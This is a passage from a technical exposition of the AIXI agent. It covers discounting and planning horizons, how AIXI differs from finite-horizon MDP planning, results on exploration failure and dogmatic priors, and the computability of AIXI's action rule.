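Other work replaces the half with an adjustable share. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this kind, describes its version as the distance the agent can plan ahead while still taking into account a proportion $1-\varepsilon$ of the available return. The effective horizon can shrink, stay the same or grow as the agent ages:

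| Weight of step $t$ | Effective horizon at step $k$ | At $k=100$ | At $k=900$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up to $m=1000$, then 0 | $\frac12(m-k+1)$ | 451 | 51 |
| $0.95^t$ | $\ln2/\ln(1/0.95)$ | 14 | 14 |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | $k$ | 100 | 900 |
| $t^{-1.5}$ | about $3k$ | 300 | 2,700 |
| $1/(t\ln^2t)$ | about $k^2$ | 10,000 | 810,000 |

Hutter objects to geometric discounting because, for any $\gamma$, some task needs a longer horizon than $\gamma$ provides. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A fixed horizon also limits how much the agent explores. For any list of weights, the counterpart to the number of remaining steps is $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon. For geometric weights it is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 steps when $\gamma=0.95$. Since 20 is less than 66, this agent never tries the gamble with a 1% chance of success, even if it lives forever. Similarly,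 in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, the Bayes-optimal policy for any $\gamma<1$ can settle permanently on an inferior option.

Raising $\gamma$ as the agent gets older to address this would make the agent inconsistent. At each step it would apply that step's discount factor to its entire future, so its objective would change from step to step. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* analyses this case as a game.

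### Horizons that grow with age

A consistent agent can still become more far-sighted if its weights depend on the absolute time step. Under power discounting, the reward at step $t$ has weight $t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$, whatever the current step is. Delaying a reward by one step reduces its weight a great deal at step 1 but hardly at all at step 1,000. The effective horizon is proportional to the agent's age, which Hutter finds appealing because people aged k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) also recommends power discounting because it combines consistency with a growing horizon.

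An agent with the weights $1/(t(t+1))$ has a quasi-horizon of $k+1$, so it will eventually explore where the geometric agent does not. It tries the 1% gamble at about step 130. From step 66 onwards, trying is better than never trying, but waiting longer is better still, because a loss of 0.4 matters less and less compared with what the agent may gain afterwards. However, the agent is short-sighted in its early steps. In the cash-in example it takes 1/2 at the first step, because step 2 has only a third of the weight of step 1.

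Hutter suggests that a window of $\beta k$ steps, which grows with the agent's age, behaves qualitatively like power discounting. But this window cuts off abruptly, so it fails the consistency test. With $\beta=2$, the agent at step $k$ looks as far as step $3k-1$ and plans to collect its reward there. That final step moves away faster than it does with a constant window, and this agent also earns 0.

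Hutter preferred the universal discount, which gives step $k$ the weight $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $k$. These weights have a finite sum, but their effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. For most $k$ they are no larger than $1/k$, and they never fall below a constant times $1/(k\log^2k)$. This discount is appealing because it excludes almost nothing. If the designers want a less patient agent, they can scale down the later rewards, and the agent will act as if it had a steeper discount.

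However, nobody can compute $K(k)$ exactly, and the weights do not decrease smoothly as $k$ grows. A number such as $2^{1000}$ has a very short program, while most numbers of similar size need about a thousand bits, so a reward at step $2^{1000}$ has a far larger weight than the same reward at a typical step of that size. This preference would be consistent, but it is hard to see why anyone would want an agent to have it.

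### The limit of infinite m

The remaining option is to let $m$ grow without bound. The value may not converge, but Hutter constructs a limiting action that always exists. For each $m$, there is a best action at step $k$. Since there are only finitely many actions, at least one is best for infinitely many values of $m$, and the agent takes one such action.

In the cash-in example, waiting is the best action at step $k$ for every $m>k$, so the limiting agent waits forever and earns 0.

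Hutter's main example, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", involves work and holidays. Days of work pay nothing, but after $\sqrt l$ consecutive days of work the agent can take $l$ days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. An agent that knows its lifetime $m$ does best to do all its work first. It works for $s$ days and then takes $s^2$ days off, with $s+s^2=m$. For $m=110$ this means 10 days of work followed by 100 rewarded days. Working for 2 days and taking 4 off, over and over, would reward only two thirds of the days, or about 73. Longer lifetimes make the advantage of a single long stretch of work even greater:

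| Lifetime $m$ | Days of work first | Total reward | Share of days rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

This is the behaviour one would want for any finite $m$. But the holiday starts later as $m$ increases, and in the limit it never starts. The agent then works forever and gets nothing for it, which is the worst possible result.

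An agent in this environment could avoid this outcome by working 1 day and taking 1 off, then working 2 and taking 4 off, then working 3 and taking 9 off, and so on. By day 110 it would have had 89 rewarded days without knowing $m$, and in the long run almost all its days would be rewarded. The limit does not yield this policy because a better one exists for each $m$. AIμ fails in the same way, so the failure does not come from AIXI's ignorance. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the rule after some experimenting and then to copy AIμ.

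Maximising the average reward over an infinite life does not solve the problem either. A finite number of steps has no effect on an infinite average, so an agent may waste its first million steps and still count as optimal. The average is more useful for judging an agent than for choosing its actions. Hutter proves that, for any summable weights that never increase, the average reward from step 1 onwards and the normalised discounted reward from step $k$ onwards approach the same limit if both limits exist. Sometimes only one does. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average tends to 1/2, but the discounted value with $\gamma=0.95$ alternates between about 0.51 and 0.49 forever.

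Shane Legg and Hutter proposed leaving the weights at 1 and allowing only environments in which the expected remaining reward shrinks to zero over time, whatever the agent does. The cash-in environment fails this condition because an agent that has not yet cashed in always has almost 1 still to gain. Under this approach, the rewards themselves can encode any preference for early or late rewards. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the designers give up a simple way to control how far ahead the agent looks.

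### Problems where m hardly matters

In many problems, the agent's lifetime divides into independent episodes, where nothing in one episode affects the percepts of another. Separate games of chess against an opponent who does not learn are an example. For AIμ, present actions cannot change the expected reward from later episodes, so that reward, like past reward, does not affect which action is best. Hutter shows that if every episode has at most $l$ steps and the agent always looks at least $l$ steps ahead, its action is the same for every choice of $m$. This also holds for a moving window and in the limit of infinite $m$. In sequence prediction, as shown earlier, a horizon of one step is enough.

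Both results assume that the agent knows its environment. AIXI has to learn, and what it learns in one episode can help it in later ones, even if the episodes are otherwise independent. In the earlier example with two programs, every step is a separate episode under either program, so AIμ would choose the same action for any $m$. But AIXI chooses the safe action with one step left and the gamble with two, because it can use what it learns in the first step to choose better in the second. If a designer sets the horizon to the length of one game, an agent that already knows its opponent will therefore play well, but one that doesn't will experiment too little.

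Hutter also warns against fitting the horizon to each problem. The same choice has to work for every problem AIXI might face, so a one-step horizon isn't justified in general just because it is enough for prediction.

### Hutter's verdict and later results

Hutter was not sure whether the choice of $m$ is "of marginal importance", provided $m$ is very large and easy to describe, such as $2^{2^{16}}$, or would prove "a central topic" for AIXI and for planning in general. He conjectured that the infinite limit gives correct behaviour in environments where distant times are only loosely connected, unlike the example of work and holidays. In 2000 he had been more optimistic, writing that most if not all problems of balancing exploration against using existing knowledge disappear with a large enough horizon, a general enough prior, or both.

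Later results contradict that optimism and suggest that the horizon is central. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment the time-averaged gap between its value and the best possible value tends to 0. Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, a result that covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

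Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, found that in deterministic computable environments, whether any agent can meet this standard depends on the discount. With geometric discounting, such an agent exists, although no algorithm can compute its policy. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, no such agent exists.

Their proof for the second case uses an environment with a safe action that pays 1/2 and another that pays 1/4. In some environments, the second action also offers a prize. If the agent repeats it from some step $t$ until step $2t$, it pays 1 from then on. For an agent whose horizon equals its age, searching for the prize and then collecting it has a normalised value of at least 5/8 at any age, compared with 1/2 for playing safe. But the prize may become available only after the agent's last search, so the agent would have to keep searching. Each search takes as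 long as its whole life so far, so its average loss would never shrink to zero. If it stops searching, it fails in the environments that do contain the prize.

With geometric discounting, the horizon stays constant, so the length of search that could matter to the agent does too. Lattimore and Hutter's successful agent explores at random in bursts of about $\log k$ steps, starting a burst at step $k$ with probability $1/k$. The bursts eventually become longer than any constant horizon, but the fraction of time the agent spends on them shrinks to zero. Lattimore and Hutter expect the same approach to work for horizons that grow no faster than $\log k$. They also expect the impossibility result to extend to computable discounts whose horizons grow in proportion to $k$ or faster.

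They also proved that if the discount is computable, no policy that assigns one fixed action to each history can achieve the stronger goal of closing the gap completely, not just on average. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*, achieved this goal with an agent that explores at random. Its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, provided its horizon is bounded.

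These results favour short horizons, but they compare an agent only with the best it can do from its current situation. An agent that has walked into an inescapable trap counts as optimal, since nothing it could do now would be better. Regret accounts for such mistakes because it compares the reward the agent has collected with what the best policy would have collected from the start. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) shows that keeping regret small relative to the time elapsed requires environments in which the agent can recover from its errors. Longer horizons help here. A growing horizon gives the optimal policy more and more time to recover, whereas a constant one, as under geometric discounting, requires the environment to allow ever faster recovery as time passes. The horizon must not grow too fast, however, and the paper gives an example of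 suitable weights whose horizon grows roughly with the square root of the agent's age.

The best growth rate therefore depends on which kind of failure matters more, and no choice of $m$ or of weights is best by every standard. Recent work still often starts from geometric discounting. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves its main results for that case and extends them to other consistent weights only if those weights decay faster than a geometric sequence. This condition excludes power discounting and Hutter's universal discount.

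## How the rule differs from finite-horizon reinforcement learning

Like AIXI, standard finite-horizon planning works backward from the last step, maximizing over actions and averaging over outcomes. But a standard planner computes a value for each state of its environment, while AIXI computes one for each history. Using histories lets AIXI drop several assumptions about the environment, but planning then requires far more computation, and some well-known guarantees about exploration no longer apply.

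### Markov decision processes and backward induction

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states and actions, with probabilities for the next state and the reward that depend only on the present state and action. The route by which the process reached that state makes no difference. In the basic planning problem, the agent knows these probabilities and can see which state it is in. Let $V_n(s)$ be the largest expected reward sum from state $s$ with $n$ steps left. Then $V_0(s)=0$ and

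$$V_n(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,[\,r(s,a,s')+V_{n-1}(s')\,]$$

Backward induction fills in a table of these values, starting with one step left and using each row to compute the next.

Suppose a machine is either good or worn. Running a good machine gives a reward of 1 and, with probability ½, leaves it worn. Running a worn machine gives a reward of 0.4 and leaves it worn. A repair takes one step, gives no reward and always leaves the machine good.

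| Steps left | Good: run | Good: repair | Worn: run | Worn: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

For example, running a good machine with two steps left is worth $1+\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0.4=1.7$. Running a good machine is always best. A worn machine is worth repairing if two or more steps remain, but not on the last step, because no time is left to benefit from the repair.

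The best policy therefore depends on the number of steps left as well as on the state. AIXI's policy also depends on the number of steps left. In the two-program example, the agent gambles with two steps left but not with one. AIXI uses the same recursion as above, with histories in place of states.

### Histories in place of states

Any environment becomes an MDP if each complete history counts as a separate state, because the history contains everything the next percept could depend on. This is how Hutter relates AIXI's recursion to Bellman's equations. The translation is exact, but no state in the resulting MDP occurs twice.

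| | Finite-horizon MDP | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| A value belongs to | A state and a number of steps left | A complete history |
| The agent sees | The current state | Percepts that may reveal only part of the situation |
| The next outcome depends on | The present state and action | Possibly everything that has happened |
| Experience comes from | Usually many episodes with resets | One life without resets |
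| If the environment is unknown | The agent estimates a model or values by trial | The agent uses a mixture of all programs that fit the history |

An agent learning an MDP can estimate transition probabilities by counting. If it has taken some action 100 times in one state and reached a certain next state 30 times, it can estimate that probability as 0.3. Ten states and two actions require 200 such estimates. AIXI's states are histories, and it visits each one at most once, so it cannot estimate probabilities this way. Instead, it generalises through its programs, since a short program that has correctly predicted thousands of percepts also predicts what will follow a new history.

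Estimating probabilities by counting past outcomes requires them to stay the same while the agent collects its data. Backward induction can handle probabilities that change from step to step, but only if the planner knows how they change. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of an environment containing other agents whose behaviour changes as they learn. Methods that improve a policy using past data wrongly assume that such an environment is stationary. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict the changes if the true environment is among its hypotheses.

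Resets limit the damage an action can do. In a task with separate episodes of 20 steps, an agent can lose at most one episode's rewards to a mistake before it returns to the start. Without resets, theorists often assume that an MDP is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. AIXI assumes neither resets nor ergodicity, so a single action may make it lose all the reward it could have earned in the rest of its life.

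In the 2000s, Hutter complained that reinforcement learning algorithms worked only when the state space was small or generalisation had effectively made it small, and that they were otherwise ad hoc or prone to diverge. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes reinforcement learning on top of large pretrained models as remarkably effective for single agents. Hutter's description of what the algorithms can do is therefore out of date, though they still lack a general guarantee.

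### The cost of keeping every history

With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, backward induction sums over up to 10 next states for each combination of step, state and action, for a total of at most $20\cdot10\cdot2\cdot10=4{,}000$ terms. Over the same 20 steps, a history tree with only 2 actions and 2 percepts per step has $4^{20}$ leaves, or about $10^{12}$.

Doubling the number of steps from 20 to 40 doubles the first figure to 8,000 and squares the second, the number of leaves. A computer that evaluated a billion leaves per second would need 18 minutes for the 20-step tree and about 38 million years for the 40-step tree.

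The saving comes from merging paths, as in the earlier shop example. For the same ten-state MDP, a tree with a separate branch for each way of reaching a state would have up to $20^{20}$ leaves, or about $10^{26}$. AIXI cannot merge paths this way because different histories may lead to different futures even if their latest percepts are identical.

### Exploration as part of the plan

Many learning algorithms explore through a separate mechanism. One common method takes a random action with a small probability, and another adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. The designer chooses the probability or the size of the bonus. AIXI needs no such mechanism because its planning tree already includes what the agent would learn from each action and how it would use that knowledge.

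Suppose an agent in a bandit problem has a familiar option that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. A new option also gives 1 or 0, and the agent considers every probability of success from 0 to 1 equally likely. The new option's expected reward is 0.5, so with one try left the agent takes the familiar one.

With two tries left, the agent can use the result of the first. A success raises its estimate for the new option to 2/3, so it would choose that option again. A failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, so it would go back to the familiar option. Trying the new option first is therefore worth

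$$0.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot0.55\approx1.108$$

compared with 1.1 for choosing the familiar option twice. The experiment costs 0.05 on the first try and gains about 0.058 on the second.

This kind of calculation defines a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the state includes the agent's beliefs about the unknown probabilities. Planning in this larger state space automatically gives the best trade-off between learning and collecting reward under those beliefs. AIXI plans in the same way, but its beliefs are about programs.

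The rule is similarly related to planning in partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), where the agent cannot see the state and plans with a probability for each state it might be in. Suppose the agent in the machine example sees only its rewards. It has just run a good machine, so the machine is worn with probability ½, and two steps remain. A repair followed by a run is worth 1. Running at once yields 0.7 on average and reveals what condition the machine was in. After a reward of 1, the machine is again worn with probability ½ and the last run is worth 0.7, while after a reward of 0.4 the machine is known to be worn and the last run is worth 0.4. Running first is therefore worth $0.7+\tfrac12\cdot0.7+\tfrac12\cdot0.4=1.25$. An agent that could see the machine's condition before choosing would expect $\tfrac12\cdot1.7+\tfrac12\cdot1=1.35$.

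AIXI's problem can be read as a POMDP whose hidden state is the program that runs the environment. In ordinary Bayes-adaptive MDPs and POMDPs, however, the planner can often merge histories that lead to the same belief. In the hidden-machine example, if the machine starts out good, the planner's probability that it is worn can only be 0 after a repair, ½ after a reward of 1, or 1 after a reward of 0.4. In a bandit with two unknown options and 20 tries, only the numbers of successes and failures for each option matter, so the planner can use 8,855 combinations of counts instead of about $4\times10^{11}$ histories. AIXI cannot merge histories this way because its mixture includes programs for which order matters, such as one that gives reward only after the agent has alternated between the two options ten times.

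Lattimore and Hutter note that Bayesian agents are normally thought to solve the exploration problem in a principled way. Hutter's early optimism about exploration, described above, fits that view. The bandit calculation supports it only as a claim about what an agent should do given its beliefs. An agent that follows such a plan may still not end up acting well in its actual environment, and AIXI often does not.

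### Heaven and hell

In some environments, no agent can reliably do well without prior knowledge. Hutter describes a pair in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and action 1 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other, the two actions have the opposite effects.

AIμ knows which environment it is in and earns $m$. An agent that does not know must choose its first action without any evidence. If it always starts with 0, it earns $m$ in the first environment and nothing in the second. If it always starts with 1, the results are reversed. If it tosses a coin, it earns an expected $m/2$ in both. Exploration doesn't help, because the first action already determines what the agent can earn.

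Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class as the lifetime grows. The example shows that no policy can be self-optimising for all computable environments. AIXI takes the action that leads to heaven under the programs with more weight, and the choice of universal machine determines which programs those are.

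Hutter concluded that the standard was too harsh, since nobody should blame an agent much for one wrong decision made without information. He proposed instead to compare AIXI's action with AIμ's after each history that AIXI produces, and to count the disagreements. A wrong first step into hell then counts as one error instead of $m$ lost rewards. He claimed, without proof, that AIXI's share of wrong decisions would tend to zero in every environment of practical relevance.

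An environment without traps can still take very long to learn. In another of Hutter's examples, one action out of a large number always gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. This is like a combination lock with 10,000 settings. An agent can fail 9,999 times before it finds the right setting, because the right one may be the last it tries, whatever order it uses. The right setting takes only about 13 bits to describe. In sequence prediction, the number of errors can be limited in proportion to this description length, but here it can grow exponentially with it, for AIXI and any other agent.

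### How AIXI stops exploring

The heaven and hell example is unfair to every agent, but Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, found a failure specific to agents like AIXI, which is that they stop exploring, as mentioned earlier. This can happen even where exploration would be harmless, and even if the agent has an infinite horizon and so unlimited time to benefit from exploring.

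Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate how this happens with a Bayesian agent that considers far fewer environments than AIXI. Action 0 always pays ½. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or it never pays at all. The agent gives "never" a probability of ½ and each starting step $i=0,1,2,\ldots$ a probability of

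$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

Rewards have a discount factor of 0.9, and the values below are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1.

At step 0, action 1 already pays with probability ¼. If it does, the agent can earn 1 forever. If it does not, the agent loses one step and can then earn ½ forever, which is worth $0.9\cdot0.5=0.45$. Testing once is therefore worth

$$\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac34\cdot0.45=0.5875$$

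This is more than the 0.5 from never testing, so the agent explores early in its life.

Now suppose it tests action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. All the later ones together had a prior probability of only 1/204, so "never" now has a probability of 102/103. Even if the agent could be sure of earning 1 forever in all the remaining cases, another test would be worth at most

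$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\cdot1\approx0.455$$

The agent therefore returns to action 0, which always gives a reward of ½ and so provides no new evidence about action 1. Its beliefs stay the same, so it never tests action 1 again.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a test is worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than 1 in 11. After a failed test at step $T$, the chance that another test succeeds is always below $1/(T+3)$, so the agent never explores again after a single failure at step 8 or later. A discount factor of 0.999 makes the agent more patient, but it still stops exploring permanently after a failure at step 998 or later.

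If action 1 starts giving a reward of 1 at step 200, the agent will still receive ½ forever. It initially gave this possibility a probability of about 1 in 81,000, and nothing it has seen contradicts it. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough about the environment, but in this example the agent is certain enough to stop even though it is wrong about action 1.

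Suppose an agent correctly settles on a safe action in some environment and stops testing the alternative after step $T$. A second environment can be identical up to step $T$ but pay 1 for the alternative from then on. This environment is also computable, since it only adds a fixed number to the first program. The agent sees the same percepts in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and loses reward in the second at every step after $T$. The gap between its value and the best possible one never closes, even on average. Lattimore and Hutter use the same form of argument for their own impossibility results, building a second environment that an agent's behaviour cannot distinguish from the first but in which that behaviour is bad.

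This is consistent with the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy. AIXI may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take. The agent in the example correctly predicts a reward of ½ at every step but remains wrong about the action it has given up.

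### Dogmatic priors

One might hope that a good agent would at least explore a reasonable amount before stopping. Jan Leike and Hutter show in the same paper that the amount depends on the universal machine, and that for some machines AIXI may never explore at all. Their construction works for any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and any small number $\varepsilon$:

1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
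2. Define a new mixture $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. This is still a universal mixture, since every environment in $\xi$ keeps a positive weight, and some universal machine corresponds to it.
3. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability. No experience can therefore change their relative weights, and $\nu$ keeps a share of $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$.
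4. Deviating leads to hell under $\nu$ and has a value of at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.
5. As long as following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$, AIXI follows $\pi$.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent assigns the threat of hell a probability of 10/11, so deviating is worth at most 0.091. A policy that earns 0.11 per step is enough to keep the agent following it forever, even if another action would give a reward of 1. The agent deviates only if the policy becomes almost worthless. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

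In a prediction task, $\pi$ might get every third bit right and the others wrong. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would do the same, while random guessing would be right half the time. In a bandit problem, AIXI with such a prior could stay forever on any option with a positive expected payoff. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this failure in the prediction task, because future punishment doesn't affect its choice.

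A designer could refute this $\nu$ by forcing the agent to deviate once and then giving it a positive reward. But the construction works for every computable policy, including one that complies during the designer's training and becomes dogmatic afterwards. Under the corresponding prior, only later deviations lead to hell, so nothing in the training contradicts it.

Such machines are also hard to exclude in a principled way. The earlier machine that makes all policies equally good stands out because it needs $m$ additional bits to run ordinary programs. The dogmatic machine needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ additional bits, or 4 bits for $\varepsilon=0.1$. An ordinary machine can also simulate the dogmatic one with a short program if $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$ are simple. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen.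 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he sought does not exist.

### What AIXI's optimality means

The usual reply is that AIXI was never supposed to win in every environment. Genewein and colleagues restated the claim in 2026: no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. Dogmatic priors do not refute this, because if an agent gives hell a probability of 10/11, no policy does better under that prior than avoiding it.

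Hutter compares AIXI with the traditional Bayesian solution to bandit problems, which assumes a uniform prior over each option's chance of success and maximises the expected reward sum. Many people consider that solution optimal, and AIXI can be regarded as optimal by construction in the same sense. The comparison is fair, but every Bayes-optimal agent is optimal under its own prior, so calling AIXI optimal is informative only if there is independent reason to trust its prior.

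The same dependence affects the Legg–Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's value over all computable environments using the universal weights. AIXI has the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same universal Turing machine. If they use different machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For a suitable choice of the test's machine, the policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

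Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result doesn't depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, but Leike and Hutter found that it holds for every policy. If a second policy does better than a first in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The first policy does better than the second in that environment, so the second does not dominate it.

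Genewein and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They write that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that training an approximate predictor on as much varied data as possible may be the remedy. They also mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. More data would improve prediction and could rule out many bad hypotheses, but it cannot rule out a hypothesis that agrees with all the data and predicts disaster for something nobody has tried.

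### Guarantees on each side

Lattimore and Hutter consider exploration well understood for bandits and for MDPs with finitely many states and fixed probabilities. Standard algorithms for ergodic MDPs can keep regret small relative to elapsed time. AIXI has no such guarantee even in a bandit problem, because a dogmatic prior can make it keep choosing a bad option forever.

A Bayesian agent with a narrower mixture than AIXI's can do better. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class. Suitable classes include bandits and ergodic MDPs, though the result for ergodic MDPs requires the horizon to grow without limit. If an agent considers only ergodic MDPs, none of its hypotheses contains a hell (an inescapable state), so the risk of entering one cannot deter it from exploring. AIXI lacks this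 guarantee because its mixture is more general. Even when placed in an ergodic MDP, it also considers environments with hells, and these can stop it from exploring.

The standard guarantees hold only under their assumptions. For example, random exploration with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ can fail to learn about events that can be observed only at ever rarer intervals. Cohen and colleagues also see no obvious way to extend bonus methods to environments without a finite set of states. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy in any computable environment, whether or not it is stationary, fully observable or ergodic. If its prior is a reasonable description of what it might face, its plan also makes the best use of a limited lifetime, which a guarantee about the distant future does not ensure.

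Other agents add enough exploration to become optimal in the long run. BayesExp maximises expected reward most of the time but explores in bursts whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a gradually falling threshold. An agent using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. Both agents' average gap to the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, which AIXI cannot achieve.

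Such exploration can destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent's value is guaranteed to approach the optimum in every computable environment, then with probability 1 the agent will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Their proof assumes only that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever.

If an agent tries some course of action only finitely often, although the opportunity keeps coming up, there is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen but in which one more try would lead to permanently high reward. An agent that is optimal in the long run in every environment therefore has to keep trying everything. If each try of something dangerous carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and it falls towards zero with further tries. For example, a boy who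 wonders whether he could fly after leaping from somewhere high enough can't rule it out without trying.

In a dangerous environment, it may be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring eventually, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor, who might be a human. It does this more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability of a handover tends to zero. If its horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the agents that explore on their own. Its safety depends on having a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the disaster that the agent is meant to avoid.

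## What can be computed and how the tree is approximated

No computer can run AIXI's action rule, for two independent reasons. No algorithm can compute the universal mixture $\xi$, and the planning tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. Planning only one step ahead would keep the tree tiny but still require $\xi$, and an agent given exact values of $\xi$ would still have to search the tree. Veness and colleagues give the running time of a full search as the number of action–percept pairs raised to the power of the number of steps. For tic-tac-toe, with 9 actions and 19,683 ways to fill the board, a nine-step search has up to $10^{47}$ paths.

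### Approaching ξ from below

Computing $\xi$ for a string of percepts requires knowing which programs print that string. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may be about to print the right percept, or it may run forever, and no algorithm can determine which in every case.

However, an algorithm can approximate $\xi$ from below. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, and so on, and adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to a running total whenever a program $q$ finishes printing the string. The total never falls and converges to $\xi$, but nobody can tell how close it is at any given point.

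Planning needs conditional probabilities, each of which is a ratio of two such totals. This ratio can rise or fall as more programs reproduce the history. Suppose the programs that have done so by now have a total weight of 1/4, and half of that weight predicts a certain percept next, so the estimate is 1/2. If a slow program of weight 1/4 then also reproduces the history but predicts a different percept, the estimate falls to 1/4.

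Such a quantity is limit computable, which means that some program produces an endless series of guesses that converge to the right value. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but the program never reports that the guess is good enough. *On the Computability of AIXI* argues that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research. If a quantity is not limit computable, an ordinary computer cannot converge to it without an oracle, an imaginary device that solves problems such as whether a program ever halts.

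Removing the programs that stop printing would make the mixture harder to compute. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Solomonoff's normalised predictor is limit computable, but a mixture restricted to programs that print forever is not, because no finite run can show that a program will never stop printing.

### Why ties are hard to detect

With a finite lifetime, the value of each action is limit computable, since it takes only finitely many sums and maxima of limit-computable numbers. But choosing the action with the highest current estimate may never settle on one. Suppose actions L and R both have a value of exactly 0.8, and after $n$ rounds of computation the estimates are 0.8 for L and $0.8+(-1)^n/n$ for R. The estimates converge, but R looks better after every even round and L after every odd one, so the choice keeps switching, and no finite number of rounds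 is enough to detect the tie.

Leike and Hutter prove that an oracle one level above limit computability is enough to resolve ties for a finite lifetime. They also construct an environment, defined by a semimeasure, in which an agent that always acts optimally needs this extra power. For exact finite-lifetime AIXI, they prove only the upper bound and that no algorithm computes the agent. They state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but they do not prove this for the exact finite-lifetime case.

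The difficulty disappears if the agent may be slightly suboptimal. It can keep its current choice until the estimate for another action exceeds the estimate for the current one by more than a small margin. Because the estimates converge, the agent switches only finitely many times, and its final choice is nearly optimal. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, a small enough margin keeps the total loss over all remaining steps below $\varepsilon$. Near-optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime is therefore limit computable. Leike and Hutter add that $\varepsilon$ may shrink towards zero as the agent ages.

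The same distinction applies to AIμ. If its environment is computable and always returns a percept, an algorithm can find near-optimal actions and detect when it has found them. Exact AIμ is limit computable, and ties are again the obstacle to computing it.

### With no last step

If the agent discounts later rewards and has no last step, the result depends on which value it maximises. The recursive value counts each reward when it arrives, while the iterative value counts rewards only in futures that continue forever.

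When rewards are nonnegative, running programs for longer and looking further ahead can only increase the total used to compute the recursive value. That total can therefore still be approximated from below, and near-optimal AIXI remains limit computable. But looking further ahead can reduce the iterative value. If a program gives rewards for 1,000 steps and stops at step 1,001, none of those rewards count, so the agent would have to know that the program never stops before counting them. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines, even near-optimal AIXI with the iterative value is not limit computable.

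A limit-computable version of AIXI still tends to stop exploring. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) therefore also gives a limit-computable version of BayesExp, the agent that explores in bursts, that keeps BayesExp's long-run guarantee.

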